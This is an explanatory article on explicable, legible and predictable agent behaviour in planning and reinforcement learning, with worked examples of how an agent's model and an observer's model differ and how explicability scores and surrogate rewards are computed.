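# Explicable policies: how agents trade optimal behaviour against what people expect, and how safety limits change their paths

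## Optimal behaviour and expected behaviour: two models of one agent

An explicable policy is a rule for choosing actions that keeps an artificial agent's behaviour close to what a person watching it expects, even when this means the agent achieves less of its own objective. The idea began in automated planning and robotics, and researchers have since applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent plans with a different model of the world from the person's, so its best course of action can look odd, or even dangerous, to the person.

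*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gave an early statement of the problem. It describes a robot told to darken a room that is too bright. The robot can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If it has trouble moving about, breaking the bulbs may well take the least effort, but the people in the room may not know about that trouble. In most later work, too, the person knows the agent's goal but is wrong or ignorant about how the agent works or how much effort its actions take.

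### The agent's model

To state the problem exactly, researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical form for decisions that follow one another and whose results depend partly on chance. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and lands in a new state. An MDP has five parts, M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states, meaning every situation the agent can be in.
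- A is the set of actions open to it.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These transition probabilities make up the dynamics of the task.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a number for how good or bad the immediate result of an action is.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the agent needs no record of how it got there.

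Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give a small example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run flat, and then someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

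A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. When the agent follows a policy it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The return is the total reward along the way, with later rewards shrunk by the discount:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and Sutton and Barto call it "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards. If every run is sure to end, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

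Because chance affects what happens, a policy has an expected return, which two functions record. In the capital-letter notation of *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π, and Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a and follows π after that. The two fit together as follows, with the sum running over every possible next state s′:

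Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)

An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted values of the possible next states, each weighted by its probability. For a policy that picks a single action in each state, Vπ(s) is the Q-value of the action it picks in s.

An optimal policy, π∗, has the highest expected return. A standard MDP always has at least one optimal policy that picks a definite action in each state and achieves the highest possible expected return from every state (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). "Optimal behaviour" is therefore well defined, but only relative to a model. Changing the dynamics, the rewards or the discount may change which policy is optimal.

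### The observer's model

A person who watches the agent also has a model of it, usually an unspoken one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes this model from the one a robot might keep of the person's abilities and plans. Explicability depends on the person's model of the robot.

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) represents the observer's model as a second MDP, ⟨S, A, Tᴴ, Rᴴ, γᴴ⟩, where H stands for the human. It has the same states and actions as the agent's model, but may have its own dynamics, reward function and discount factor. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) uses nearly the same set-up, except that the agent and the observer share a discount factor. Using the same states and actions for both models is restrictive because it implies that the person and the machine divide the world up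 in the same way. This is plausible in a shared workspace, but less so for a machine with unfamiliar sensors or abilities.

The observer's model yields an expected policy, the rule the observer thinks the agent will follow. Hanni and colleagues derive it by assuming that the observer is rational and expects a policy more if it has a higher expected return in the observer's model. The most expected policy is then the optimal policy in that model. Gong and Zhang relax this assumption to "noisy" rationality, which allows for people's limited ability to calculate. Researchers have several other ways to score how expected a behaviour is, but all of them need some account of what the observer has in mind.

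This literature treats the agent's model as the true one. That is a reasonable working assumption for the dynamics, since a road is either slippery or it isn't. It is harder to justify for rewards, because engineers write the agent's reward function, and a person who would weigh speed against comfort differently isn't mistaken.

An agent can use the observer's model to guide its planning, but it still needs its own model. Sreedharan and colleagues explain that the plans a person expects may be very inefficient for the robot, or impossible for it to carry out.

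### Where the two models part

Researchers have studied differences in dynamics the most. Gong and Zhang describe a drone that normally flies almost straight to its destination. A heavy wind makes the straight path impossible, but the person on the ground does not know about the wind. The best remaining path under the drone's model is a wide curve with few sharp turns. A zigzag path is less efficient, but it stays closer to the straight line the person expects, so it is likely to seem more natural. The zigzag is therefore the explicable choice, although it is not the best path under either model.

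Some evidence suggests that people misjudge dynamics in this way. Gong and Zhang showed participants how a simulated car braked on an ordinary road when the car ahead slowed abruptly, then told them it was a sleety day and asked which braking behaviour they expected. Twelve of the 14 valid participants expected the car to slow down effectively, as if the road were dry. The sample is small, and watching a normal stop first may have pushed participants towards that answer. Still, the error is familiar among drivers and would be dangerous on a real road.

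The optimal and expected policies can differ when the agent and the observer assume different rewards, even if they agree on every probability. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's interactive *Cliff Walking Problem*, the user can change an agent's penalty for falling off a cliff. When the penalty is set to zero, the computed policy switches to the shortest route. An observer who underestimates the designers' penalty for falling would similarly expect the agent to walk closer to the edge than it does.

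The observer may also assume the wrong discount factor, γ, which has a subtler effect. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 at the next step, or wait three more steps for a reward of 15. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 15 × 0.9³, or about 10.9, so the agent waits. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.8 values the later reward at about 7.7, so they expect the agent to take the 10 at once, and it seems to them to have stalled when it waits.

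Other mismatches lie partly outside the MDP. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that in urban search and rescue, a person and a robot may start with the same model, then diverge as the robot's better sensors pick up more information. The two may also differ in computing power, so the person could have a perfectly accurate model and still fail to work out the best plan. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, adds constraints and the planning method to what the person and robot need to know about each other.

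Most formulations hold the observer's model of the robot fixed for the whole task. In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021), the person's beliefs about the robot can instead change with each action it takes. A fixed model suits an ingrained bias better than a lack of information, which a few minutes of watching the robot might correct.

### Why surprise matters

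Behaviour can surprise people even when nothing has gone wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who plays the best possible move in a chess game, which astonishes us because it does not fit our model of toddlers. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) applies the same reasoning to robots, whose behaviour can be optimal but still need an explanation because the user did not expect it.

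Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent's unexpected behaviour adds to the mental load of the people around it and may put them at risk. Gong and Zhang, citing earlier work, add that it can erode trust and make a team perform worse. In their own user study, they asked people how much they liked the behaviour but did not measure trust. Coordination can also fail, for example when a person reaches for a box where they expected the robot to put it and it isn't there. A supervisor who doesn't expect the behaviour may also stop an agent that was working well.

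### Three routes past a cliff

Suppose an agent has to pass a cliff to reach a goal. Reaching the goal adds 100 to its return and each step subtracts 1, with no discounting. The agent can go along the edge in 6 steps, take a middle path in 8, or keep well away from the cliff in 10. If the agent doesn't slip, the returns are 94, 92 and 90. Hanni and colleagues report the same 94 and 90 for the edge path and the longest detour in one of their test worlds, a type of cliff problem that goes back to Sutton and Barto's textbook. The middle path and the slip chances below are illustrative.

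Each route has five exposed steps. The agent's chance of slipping on each one is 5% on the edge, 1% on the middle path and zero on the far path. A fall ends the run with a total return of −100, however many steps came before it.

| Route | Steps | Slip chance per exposed step | Chance of reaching the goal | Return without slips | Expected return with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 6 | 5% | 77.4% | 94 | 50.1 |
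| Middle | 8 | 1% | 95.1% | 92 | 82.6 |
| Far | 10 | 0 | 100% | 90 | 90 |

For the edge route, the agent gets through all five exposed steps with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. The expected return is 0.774 × 94 + 0.226 × (−100), or about 50.1. The calculation for the middle route is the same, but with 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. The last two columns are the Q-values of choosing each of the three routes at the starting point, without and with slips, respectively.

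In case A, the observer believes the agent might slip, but slips never happen. Under the agent's model, the edge scores 94, the middle 92 and the far route 90. Under the observer's model, the far route also scores 90, but the middle scores 82.6 and the edge 50.1. The agent takes the edge, and to the observer it seems to be taking an unreasonable risk to save four steps. If the far route is safe, the observer only has to believe in a slip chance of just over 0.4% per exposed step to rate the edge below it. One safe crossing need not change the observer's mind, because the observer's model already gave the edge route a 77% chance of success.

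In case B the slips are real, but the observer does not know about them. In the agent's model, the paths from best to worst are far, middle, edge. The observer's model has the reverse order, so the observer sees the agent take a long detour for no visible reason. Hanni and colleagues describe a similar situation with a robot arm that hands over a box. The obvious place to put the box is the spot nearest the person, but a cup stands beside it. If the cup is full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock, and the person may not be able to tell whether it is full.

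The agent and the observer rank the routes in opposite orders in both cases, but the agent loses far more in case B by doing what the observer expects. In case A, it takes the far route and gives up 4 points out of 94. In case B, it takes the edge, its expected return drops from 90 to 50.1, and it falls on nearly a quarter of its runs. Both rank the middle route second in each case. Taking that route lowers the agent's expected return by 2 points in case A and about 7.4 in case B, where it also brings roughly a 5% chance of a fall.

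## Explicable, predictable, legible and preferred behaviour

In the cliff example, the observer knew the agent's goal and was wrong only about the chance of a slip. Often people do not know the goal. For example, when a robot arm reaches towards two bottles on a table, the person opposite has to work out which one it will take. Roboticists call motion legible when it makes the goal easy to infer, and predictable when it matches what someone who already knows the goal expects. Legibility, predictability and explicability are distinct, and an agent can gain one by giving up another.

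### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, treated the two as inferences in opposite directions. An observer who knows the goal anticipates the path, and an observer who sees the path infers the goal. If ξ (xi) is the trajectory and G is the agent's true goal, then:

- predictable motion maximises P(ξ | G), the probability of the trajectory given the goal;
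- legible motion maximises P(G | ξ), the probability of the goal given the trajectory seen so far.

Bayes' rule connects them, with the sum running over every goal G′ that the observer thinks possible:

P(G | ξ) = P(ξ | G) P(G) / Σ P(ξ | G′) P(G′)

P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to goal G before the agent moves. Suppose the observer considers two goals equally likely, and the agent is heading for the first. It can go straight there or take a path that curves away from the second goal.

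| Path | Probability if heading for the first goal | Probability if heading for the second goal | Observer's resulting belief in the first goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Bowed | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The equal priors cancel, so the belief in the first goal is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67, after the straight path and 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.02), or about 0.94, after the bowed path. The straight path is more predictable and the bowed path is more legible. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* that a path can gain legibility by becoming more likely under the true goal or less likely under the others. The bowed path is more legible because it is only one-fifteenth as likely as the straight path under the second goal, while it is half as likely under the first.

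The prior affects only legibility. If the observer starts out thinking the second goal four times as likely as the first, their belief in the first goal is 0.33 after the straight path and 0.79 after the bowed one. The predictability of each path stays the same, because that measure takes the goal as given.

Researchers usually derive the path probabilities by assuming that people expect efficient movement. To find the probability of a partial path, they add its cost so far to the lowest cost of finishing from there, then subtract the lowest cost of the whole trip. The result is the cost of the detour. The probability falls exponentially as this cost rises, with each extra unit multiplying the probability by about 0.37.

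Any path that reaches its goal gives the goal away in the end, so a measure of legibility has to favour early clarity. The usual score is an average of the observer's belief in the true goal over the whole trip, with weights that fall steadily to zero at the finish time T:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | ξ up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

Suppose an observer looks three times, and the weights are 3, 2 and 1. A path that produces beliefs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95 scores 0.61, while one that produces 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 scores 0.86, although both leave the observer equally sure at the last look.

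A weakness of this score is that it depends only on how probable a path is under one goal relative to the others. A wild swerve with a probability of 0.003 under the first goal and 0.00001 under the second would leave the observer 99.7% sure of the first goal, even though such a path would be very unlikely under either. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how surprising the robot's path could become. In their studies with novice users, exaggerating the motion made it easier to read up to that limit, but beyond it people became confused and less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

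Sometimes the most predictable path is also the most legible, because the efficient route to the true goal would make little sense for any other goal. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, test for this by calling a scene ambiguous if, on the efficient path, the observer's belief in the true goal exceeds belief in some other goal by less than a set margin. In the example above, the straight path gives a belief of 0.67 in the true goal and 0.33 in the other, so with a margin of 0.5 the agent should take the bowed path. Their robot controller uses a simpler geometric version of the test and moves expressively only in ambiguous scenes.

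### Which intention the motion makes clear

The formulas leave open what counts as a goal. In a corridor a robot's destination is usually obvious, and a person walking towards it needs to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared the two kinds of signal in a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. They recruited 45 people from a university, with an average age of 22, who walked back and forth putting stickers on easels while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each participant met five versions of the robot's controller, in a balanced order:

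- The first version made the robot's destination legible.
- The second signalled a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random.
- The third signalled a passing side too, but chose the one the pedestrian seemed less likely to take.
- The fourth, an existing method called Social Momentum, exaggerated whichever passing side was already emerging between the two.
- The fifth had no legibility term and served as the baseline.

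Making the destination legible did not help. Participants rated that version's competence at 4.62 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with about 5.05 for both the baseline and the random-side version, and 5.66 and 5.75 for the two adaptive versions. Both adaptive versions scored significantly higher than the destination version and the baseline, which did not differ significantly from each other. People also changed speed more abruptly around the destination version than around any of the three versions that signalled a side.

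In a further, unplanned analysis, the researchers measured how early each pair settled on a comfortable passing distance. With the side-signalling versions, this happened 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before the pair came closest to each other, compared with 0.28 seconds for the baseline and 0.08 seconds for the destination version.

It is less clear that legibility produced these benefits. Participants rated whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going, and their answers did not differ significantly between versions. This was the study's most direct question about legibility, although "where" fits a destination better than a passing side. People may also have been responding partly to courtesy, because a robot that moves aside early gets out of the way. The adaptive versions did about a fifth of the work of avoiding a collision, roughly twice the share of the destination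 version. The random-side version is better evidence for the value of the signal, because it ignored what the pedestrian was doing and pairs still settled earlier than with the baseline, but participants did not rate it as more competent than the baseline.

Another 45 people then walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only the two adaptive versions and the baseline, and their ratings of the three did not differ significantly. They still walked more smoothly around Social Momentum than around the baseline. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones.

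Legible motion can also reveal what a robot has inferred about a person's goal, rather than a goal of its own. In shared autonomy, a robot arm helps a user who steers it with a joystick, so the only goal is the user's. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the arm move to show which object the robot has inferred the user wants. If the arm heads for a cup when the user wants the tissue beside it, the user can see the mistake early and correct it. The motion is then highly legible, though the user neither expected nor wanted it. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the robot's inference better and put in less effort than with standard assistance.

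### What explicability adds

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, set out a taxonomy of these terms. They define explicability as how closely a plan matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and they allow the robot's and the observer's models to differ. They note that research on robot motion mostly assumes the two share a model, since nearly everyone expects a short path. That assumption is harder to make for tasks made up of many different actions, where people's expectations vary widely.

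Legibility does not measure the surprise that such a difference causes. In case A at the cliff, the observer wrongly believes the agent can slip, but knows its only possible goal. All three routes are therefore fully legible, but the edge route still seems reckless to the observer. Conversely, a straight path towards one of two neighbouring bottles can be exactly what the observer would expect for that bottle and still leave them unsure which bottle is the robot's goal.

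If the two models match completely, the agent's optimal behaviour is already explicable. But an observer may still not know which of several goals the agent has, or which of several equally good plans it will follow. For this reason, Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that the need for explicable behaviour will fade as people get used to an agent's quirks, while legibility and predictability will still matter.

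Under their definition, a plan already under way becomes more predictable as the number of ways it could plausibly finish goes down. Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a cell one step to the right and two steps up. It has three shortest routes, all explicable to someone who expects a shortest route. Moving right first is more predictable because it leaves only one shortest route, while moving up first leaves two, and the observer has to wait to find out which the robot will take.

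A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. In another of their grid examples, a robot with an arm sticking out avoids the direct route because the arm might hit a wall. After the robot's first moves, an observer can predict the rest, but would not have expected the plan as a whole.

Sreedharan and colleagues fit all three ideas into a single probabilistic framework by adding a catch-all hypothesis that the observer's model cannot account for the robot's behaviour. Explicable behaviour keeps the observer's model more believable than the catch-all. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.1 and assigns a probability of 0.05 to any particular path. If the observer knows the goal, the straight path from the earlier example leaves them 99% sure that their model is right, while the wild swerve leaves them only 35% sure. The framework sets the catch-all's prior to zero for legible behaviour,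 which is why legibility alone puts no limit on exaggeration.

### One word for several ideas

Authors do not use these words consistently. Goyal and colleagues define predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer expects of an agent with a known intent, which is almost exactly how Chakraborti and colleagues define explicability. The two meanings of "predictable" can also rank the same routes differently. The three shortest routes on the grid above are equally probable given the goal, so they are equally predictable by the 2013 formula, but the route that starts to the right is more predictable when measured by the number of ways left to finish.

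In the taxonomy, "legible" applies only to goals, while Sreedharan and colleagues extend it to any feature of the robot's model that the observer is unsure about. They also use "plan legibility" for cases where the goal is known and someone with a limited view is trying to work out the plan. Others would call this predictability.

The 2015 task-planning paper by Zhang and colleagues likens legibility in earlier work on robot motion to its own notion of predictability. In the 2015 paper, the observer knows the goal and tries to guess the robot's next subtask, so the comparison holds only if a subtask counts as a goal. The paper calls an action explicable if the observer can associate it with some subtask. Chakraborti and colleagues object that people can often make sense of an action they did not expect, as an example in the 2015 paper illustrates. A rover picks up a box, and the observer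 expects it to store the box. Instead, the rover drives towards a site it has to observe. The observer can still label this action "observe", so it counts as explicable. The observer has no label only when the rover turns back for no apparent reason.

The table gives the main senses, along with preference, which the next part takes up.

| Term | What the observer knows or wants | When behaviour has the quality |
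|---|---|---|
| Explicable | Knows the goal, but may have the wrong model of the agent | It is close to a plan the observer would expect |
| Predictable (whole path) | Knows the goal | It is the most probable path to that goal |
| Predictable (under way) | Knows the goal and has seen the start | Few plausible ways to finish remain |
| Legible | Does not know which of several goals the agent has | Its early part points to the true goal |
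| Preferred | Wants some outcomes more than others | It brings about what the observer wants |

### Expecting and preferring

People can expect behaviour they dislike. Someone who owns a badly programmed robot vacuum cleaner may expect it to start at six every morning and wish that it wouldn't. Expectation and preference are often harder to tell apart. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that does not vacuum while elderly residents are asleep. The residents may prefer not to hear the noise, or they may expect that nobody would design a robot to vacuum at such an hour. Chakraborti and colleagues also warn that participants in experiments may report what they would like when asked what they expect, and they consider two early studies of explicable planning open to this problem.

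They also suggest that the distinction may not affect the algorithm. It does matter when an agent learns its reward from people, because a false belief about the dynamics can then look like an unusual preference. In case B at the cliff, the slips are real but the person does not know about them, so the person guides the agent along the edge, which is the best route in their model. A learning program that has the true chance of slipping, and assumes the person knows it too, searches for a reward function that makes the edge the best route.

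If the program can change only the value of a fall, it has to raise that value from −100 to at least +83. With anything lower, the middle route would have a higher expected return than the edge. The program therefore infers that the person finds a fall nearly as good as reaching the goal. An agent that optimises this reward will take the edge, although the person never wanted it to fall. A program that allows for human error would still overestimate the value of a fall, but by less.

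Gong and Zhang's *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020) addresses how to learn rewards from people who have biased beliefs about a system's dynamics. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) reports an experiment on the same problem, using demonstrations from a user with a mistaken model of how the system moved. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind a person's behaviour, failed to recover the right reward. The researchers' algorithm learned an accurate reward when it first learned the user's mistaken model and took it into account.

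Some false beliefs do little harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The error in the learned reward correlated more closely with how far their behaviour departed from what the learner assumed than with the size of the false belief. At the cliff, someone who thinks the chance of slipping on the edge is 3% per step, when it is really 5%, still picks the far route, so their choice doesn't mislead the program about how they feel about falling.

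### Rewards written from a mistaken model

The same mismatch can cause trouble when a person writes the reward function directly. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) assume that the person chooses a reward that would produce the outcome they want in their own model, but the agent optimises it in a different one. The authors call the reward misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the agent fails to meet the person's expectations.

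Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it, so they reward the agent for pressing the wrong one and the agent ends up in the unsafe state. Rewarding the other switch would work, but the supervisor would reject that reward because in their model it leads to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this case to prove that sometimes no single reward function is right in both models. The example depends on rewarding the agent for the press itself. If the supervisor could reward the agent for reaching the safe state, the same reward would work in both models.

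"Expectations" here means limits the person sets on how often the agent visits certain states, such as zero for a forbidden state and above zero for a goal state. They describe what the person wants to happen and don't require the agent to achieve it in the way the person has in mind. If the agent reaches the safe state by pressing the switch the supervisor thinks is unsafe, it is aligned with expectations in this sense, but its behaviour is inexplicable because the supervisor expected it to press the other switch.

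Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm tries to recover these wishes from the reward. It works out which policies would be optimal in the person's model. A state that all of these policies visit may be a goal, and a state that none of them visits may be forbidden. The agent then looks in its own model for a policy that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If no such policy exists, it asks the person about the states that prevent one.

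The researchers tested this on five kinds of grid world. The algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task and the size of the grid, and took under four minutes even on the largest grids. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about a true one, used no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new algorithm violated none, as its design guarantees when the answers are correct. No people took part, and the answers came from the known solution. The researchers also gave the algorithm a complete model of the person's beliefs, which an agent working with real people would first have to learn.

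## Scoring and learning what an observer expects

To weigh its own return against an observer's expectations, an agent needs a score for how well its behaviour fits them. Sreedharan and colleagues give a general method for computing this explicability score, in which a plan scores higher the closer it is to the nearest plan the observer expects. The method doesn't specify how to measure distance or how to find out what the observer expects, and researchers have done both in quite different ways. These choices matter because two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders.

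### Counting the actions that make sense

Zhang and colleagues did without an explicit model of the observer. They assumed that people understand a robot by working out which task each of its actions serves, so their method starts with people labelling the actions in example plans. An action can have one label, several, or none if the person can't see the point of it. The score is the share of actions with at least one label:

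explicability = labelled actions / all actions

In the rover example, the person labels each action as it happens, without knowing what comes next. They label both driving to the box and loading it "collect", label the unexpected move towards the observation site "observe", and give the move back no label. Three of the four actions have a label, so the score at this point is 3/4, or 0.75.

A robot can't ask someone to label every plan it considers, so Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional random field to predict the labels. This statistical model assigns a probability to a whole sequence of labels, given a sequence of observations. In the chain version they used, each label depends on features of the action and on the neighbouring label, so "store" can become more likely after "collect". The features include the action and the facts that hold after it, such as where the rover is and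 what it is carrying. They can also include how smoothly the robot moves or how close it is to a person. The robot can then pick the best-scoring plan from a list, or use the predicted score to guide its search.

The researchers first tested this in simulation, on a 4 × 4 grid where the rover had to visit some places the observer did not know about. A program stood in for the person and withheld a label from any action that brought the rover no closer to finishing the known goal. After training on 1,000 plans, the model predicted scores that were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones. Despite this wide margin, the predictions were good enough for choosing between plans. When the rover had several of these hidden errands, the plan with the highest predicted score of 20 plans was clearly more explicable than one picked at random. A planner guided by the paper's related predictability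 score produced only slightly longer plans, averaging about 24.6 steps compared with 23.1 for a standard planner.

They then tested the method on people, using a physical robot that built towers from blocks. All the blocks looked alike, but some were heavy and took the robot more effort to pick up. The optimal plan, which needed the least effort, could therefore include extra moves that seemed pointless, such as stacking two light blocks on a heavy one where it stood instead of moving the heavy one. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight towers. They gave a label to 97.3% of the actions in the plans designed to be explicable and 77.8% of those in the optimal plans. On average, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the optimal plans 6.92. The ratings were also consistent with the share of labelled actions, which suggests that the score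 captures something people recognise. The test was easy, though, because "Building tower" was the only label and the researchers chose problems where the optimal plan was likely to look odd.

This share ignores how serious an odd action is. A robot that breaks a light bulb during a 20-step plan could still score 0.95. Padding a plan also raises its score. If the rover follows its four actions with four more that all make sense, its score rises from 0.75 to 0.875, even though it still turned back for no apparent reason.

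### Measuring the distance to an expected plan

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, assumed that the robot does have the observer's model. They took the cheapest plans in that model as the expected ones and compared the robot's plan with the nearest of them, using three existing measures of distance:

- Action distance is the share of distinct actions, out of all those in either plan, that the two plans don't have in common.
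- Causal-link distance makes the same comparison between links, where a link is an action, a fact it brings about and the next action, which needs that fact.
- State-sequence distance compares the facts that hold after each step, and treats any leftover steps in the longer plan as complete mismatches.

All three distances run from 0 to 1, but they can give very different values for the same two plans. Suppose a car changes lanes in three small moves and then switches on its indicator, while the observer expects the indicator first. The plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is zero. If the state records only the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the two plans' states have no facts in common after each of the first three steps and match after the fourth, so the state-sequence distance is 0.75.

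Kulkarni and colleagues asked people to mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not. They used the share of actions marked explicable as the plan's rating, then fitted a regression that predicts the rating from all three distances. For the driving version, 20 licensed drivers supplied 159 ratings of 40 simulated plans. The drivers also answered eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave, and the researchers built the observer's model from the majority answers. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. The researchers left out two other questions because opinion was split.

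The best regression was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 90% of the variation in ratings in the driving task and 75% in a second task with a delivery robot. A linear method explained only 54% and 31%, so the relationship between people's ratings and the distances may not be linear. But the driving ratings cover only 40 different plans, and a random forest is flexible enough to fit so few cases closely without predicting new ones as well.

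Searching for a high-scoring plan is harder than searching for a low-cost one, because the score can fall as the plan grows. In one of Kulkarni and colleagues' examples, a car turns left, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Only the first two actions make sense, so the score drops from 1 to 2/3. A planner that always extends the highest-scoring partial plan and stops at the first complete one could therefore miss a better plan. The researchers' algorithm, reconciliation search, keeps searching after it finds a solution. It looks for all loop-free plans within a cost limit, and finds more explicable ones as it goes.

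Ten people gave the explicable plan a higher average score than the optimal plan it was compared with on all 13 new driving problems. In six of the problems the explicable plan was also optimal, so the car only had to pick the right one from several optimal plans. In the other seven it was not optimal. In the delivery experiment, a one-armed Fetch robot served drinks and carried electronic devices. The optimal plan was to take both on one tray, while the explicable plan was to make separate trips. Nine people gave the explicable plans higher scores, and the lowest scores went to plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices.

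These ratings may reflect approval as well as expectation, since several of the questions behind the driving model asked what the car "should" do.

### Comparing distributions of trajectories

Both methods were designed for worlds in which an action always has the same result. In Explicable Policy Search, a reinforcement learning method, Gong and Zhang deal with chance by comparing probabilities. Let p_A(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ when the agent follows its policy in the real world, and p_H(τ) the probability of the same trajectory in the observer's model. The explicability score is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

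score = −D_KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = −Σ p_A(τ) log [p_A(τ) / p_H(τ)]

The sum runs over all trajectories, and the logarithms are natural. The score is zero if the two distributions match exactly and negative otherwise.

Gong and Zhang considered a simpler score, the average probability that the observer's model gives to the agent's trajectories. They rejected it because they wanted the most explicable policy to produce each trajectory exactly as often as the observer expects. To see the effect of this requirement in the cliff example, suppose that in case A, where the observer wrongly fears a slip, the observer gives the far route a probability of 0.7, the middle route 0.2 and the edge 0.1. If we ignore slips, each route is one trajectory. The table compares four policies using the KL score, the average log-probability of the agent's trajectories in the observer's model, and the expected return in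 the observer's model, which Hanni and colleagues used as their score in 2023.

| Agent's policy | Negative KL divergence | Average log-probability | Observer's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always far | −0.36 | −0.36 | 90 |
| Always middle | −1.61 | −1.61 | 82.6 |
| Always edge | −2.30 | −2.30 | 50.1 |
| Far 70%, middle 20%, edge 10% | 0 | −0.80 | 84.5 |

All three scores rank the three policies that always take the same route in the same order. They differ on the policy that picks a route at random using the observer's probabilities. This policy is perfect under the KL score and ranks above always taking the far route, but it ranks below the far route under the other two scores.

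The right order depends on what the observer's probabilities mean. If the observer expects to watch 100 crossings and see about ten of them along the edge, an agent that never goes near the edge departs from that expectation. But the 0.7 may only reflect the observer's doubt about which route the agent has settled on. In that case, the far route is the least surprising choice on any given run, and an agent that randomises will alarm the observer one time in ten to get a better score. This kind of doubt seems more common when someone is watching a single machine do a single job.

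A trajectory includes the results of actions as well as the actions, so the KL score also depends on the observer's beliefs about the dynamics. In case B, where the slips are real, the observer expects the agent to take the edge. If they think a slip is impossible, a fall has probability zero in their model, and the edge route scores minus infinity even though it is the route they expect. If they believe the chance of a slip is 0.1% per exposed step, the real chance of 5% lowers the edge's score by only about 0.67. In case A, the observer makes the opposite error of expecting slips that never happen, which lowers the edge's score less, by about 0.26.

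Gong and Zhang point out that an agent trained this way has an incentive to avoid places where the observer is wrong about the dynamics. At the cliff in case B, this favours safety. But the incentive is a side effect of the score, and its strength depends on how wrong the observer is, not on how harmful a fall would be.

### Learning a surrogate reward

To calculate the KL score directly, the agent would need the dynamics the observer believes in, T_H, and the policy the observer expects, π_H, both of which exist only in the observer's head. Gong and Zhang's central result is that the agent can instead use a single function that combines the two.

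The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, ρ(s₀), multiplied by the probability of every action and every result along the way. With Π standing for a product over the steps:

p_A(τ) = ρ(s₀) Π π(a | s) T_A(s′ | s, a)

p_H(τ) = ρ(s₀) Π π_H(a | s) T_H(s′ | s, a)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The starting state has the same probability in both lines, so it cancels, and the score becomes

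−D_KL = E Σ [log T_H + log π_H − log T_A − log π]

where E is the average over the trajectories the agent actually produces and the sum runs over the steps. Only the first two terms involve the observer. Their sum is the surrogate reward:

u = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s)

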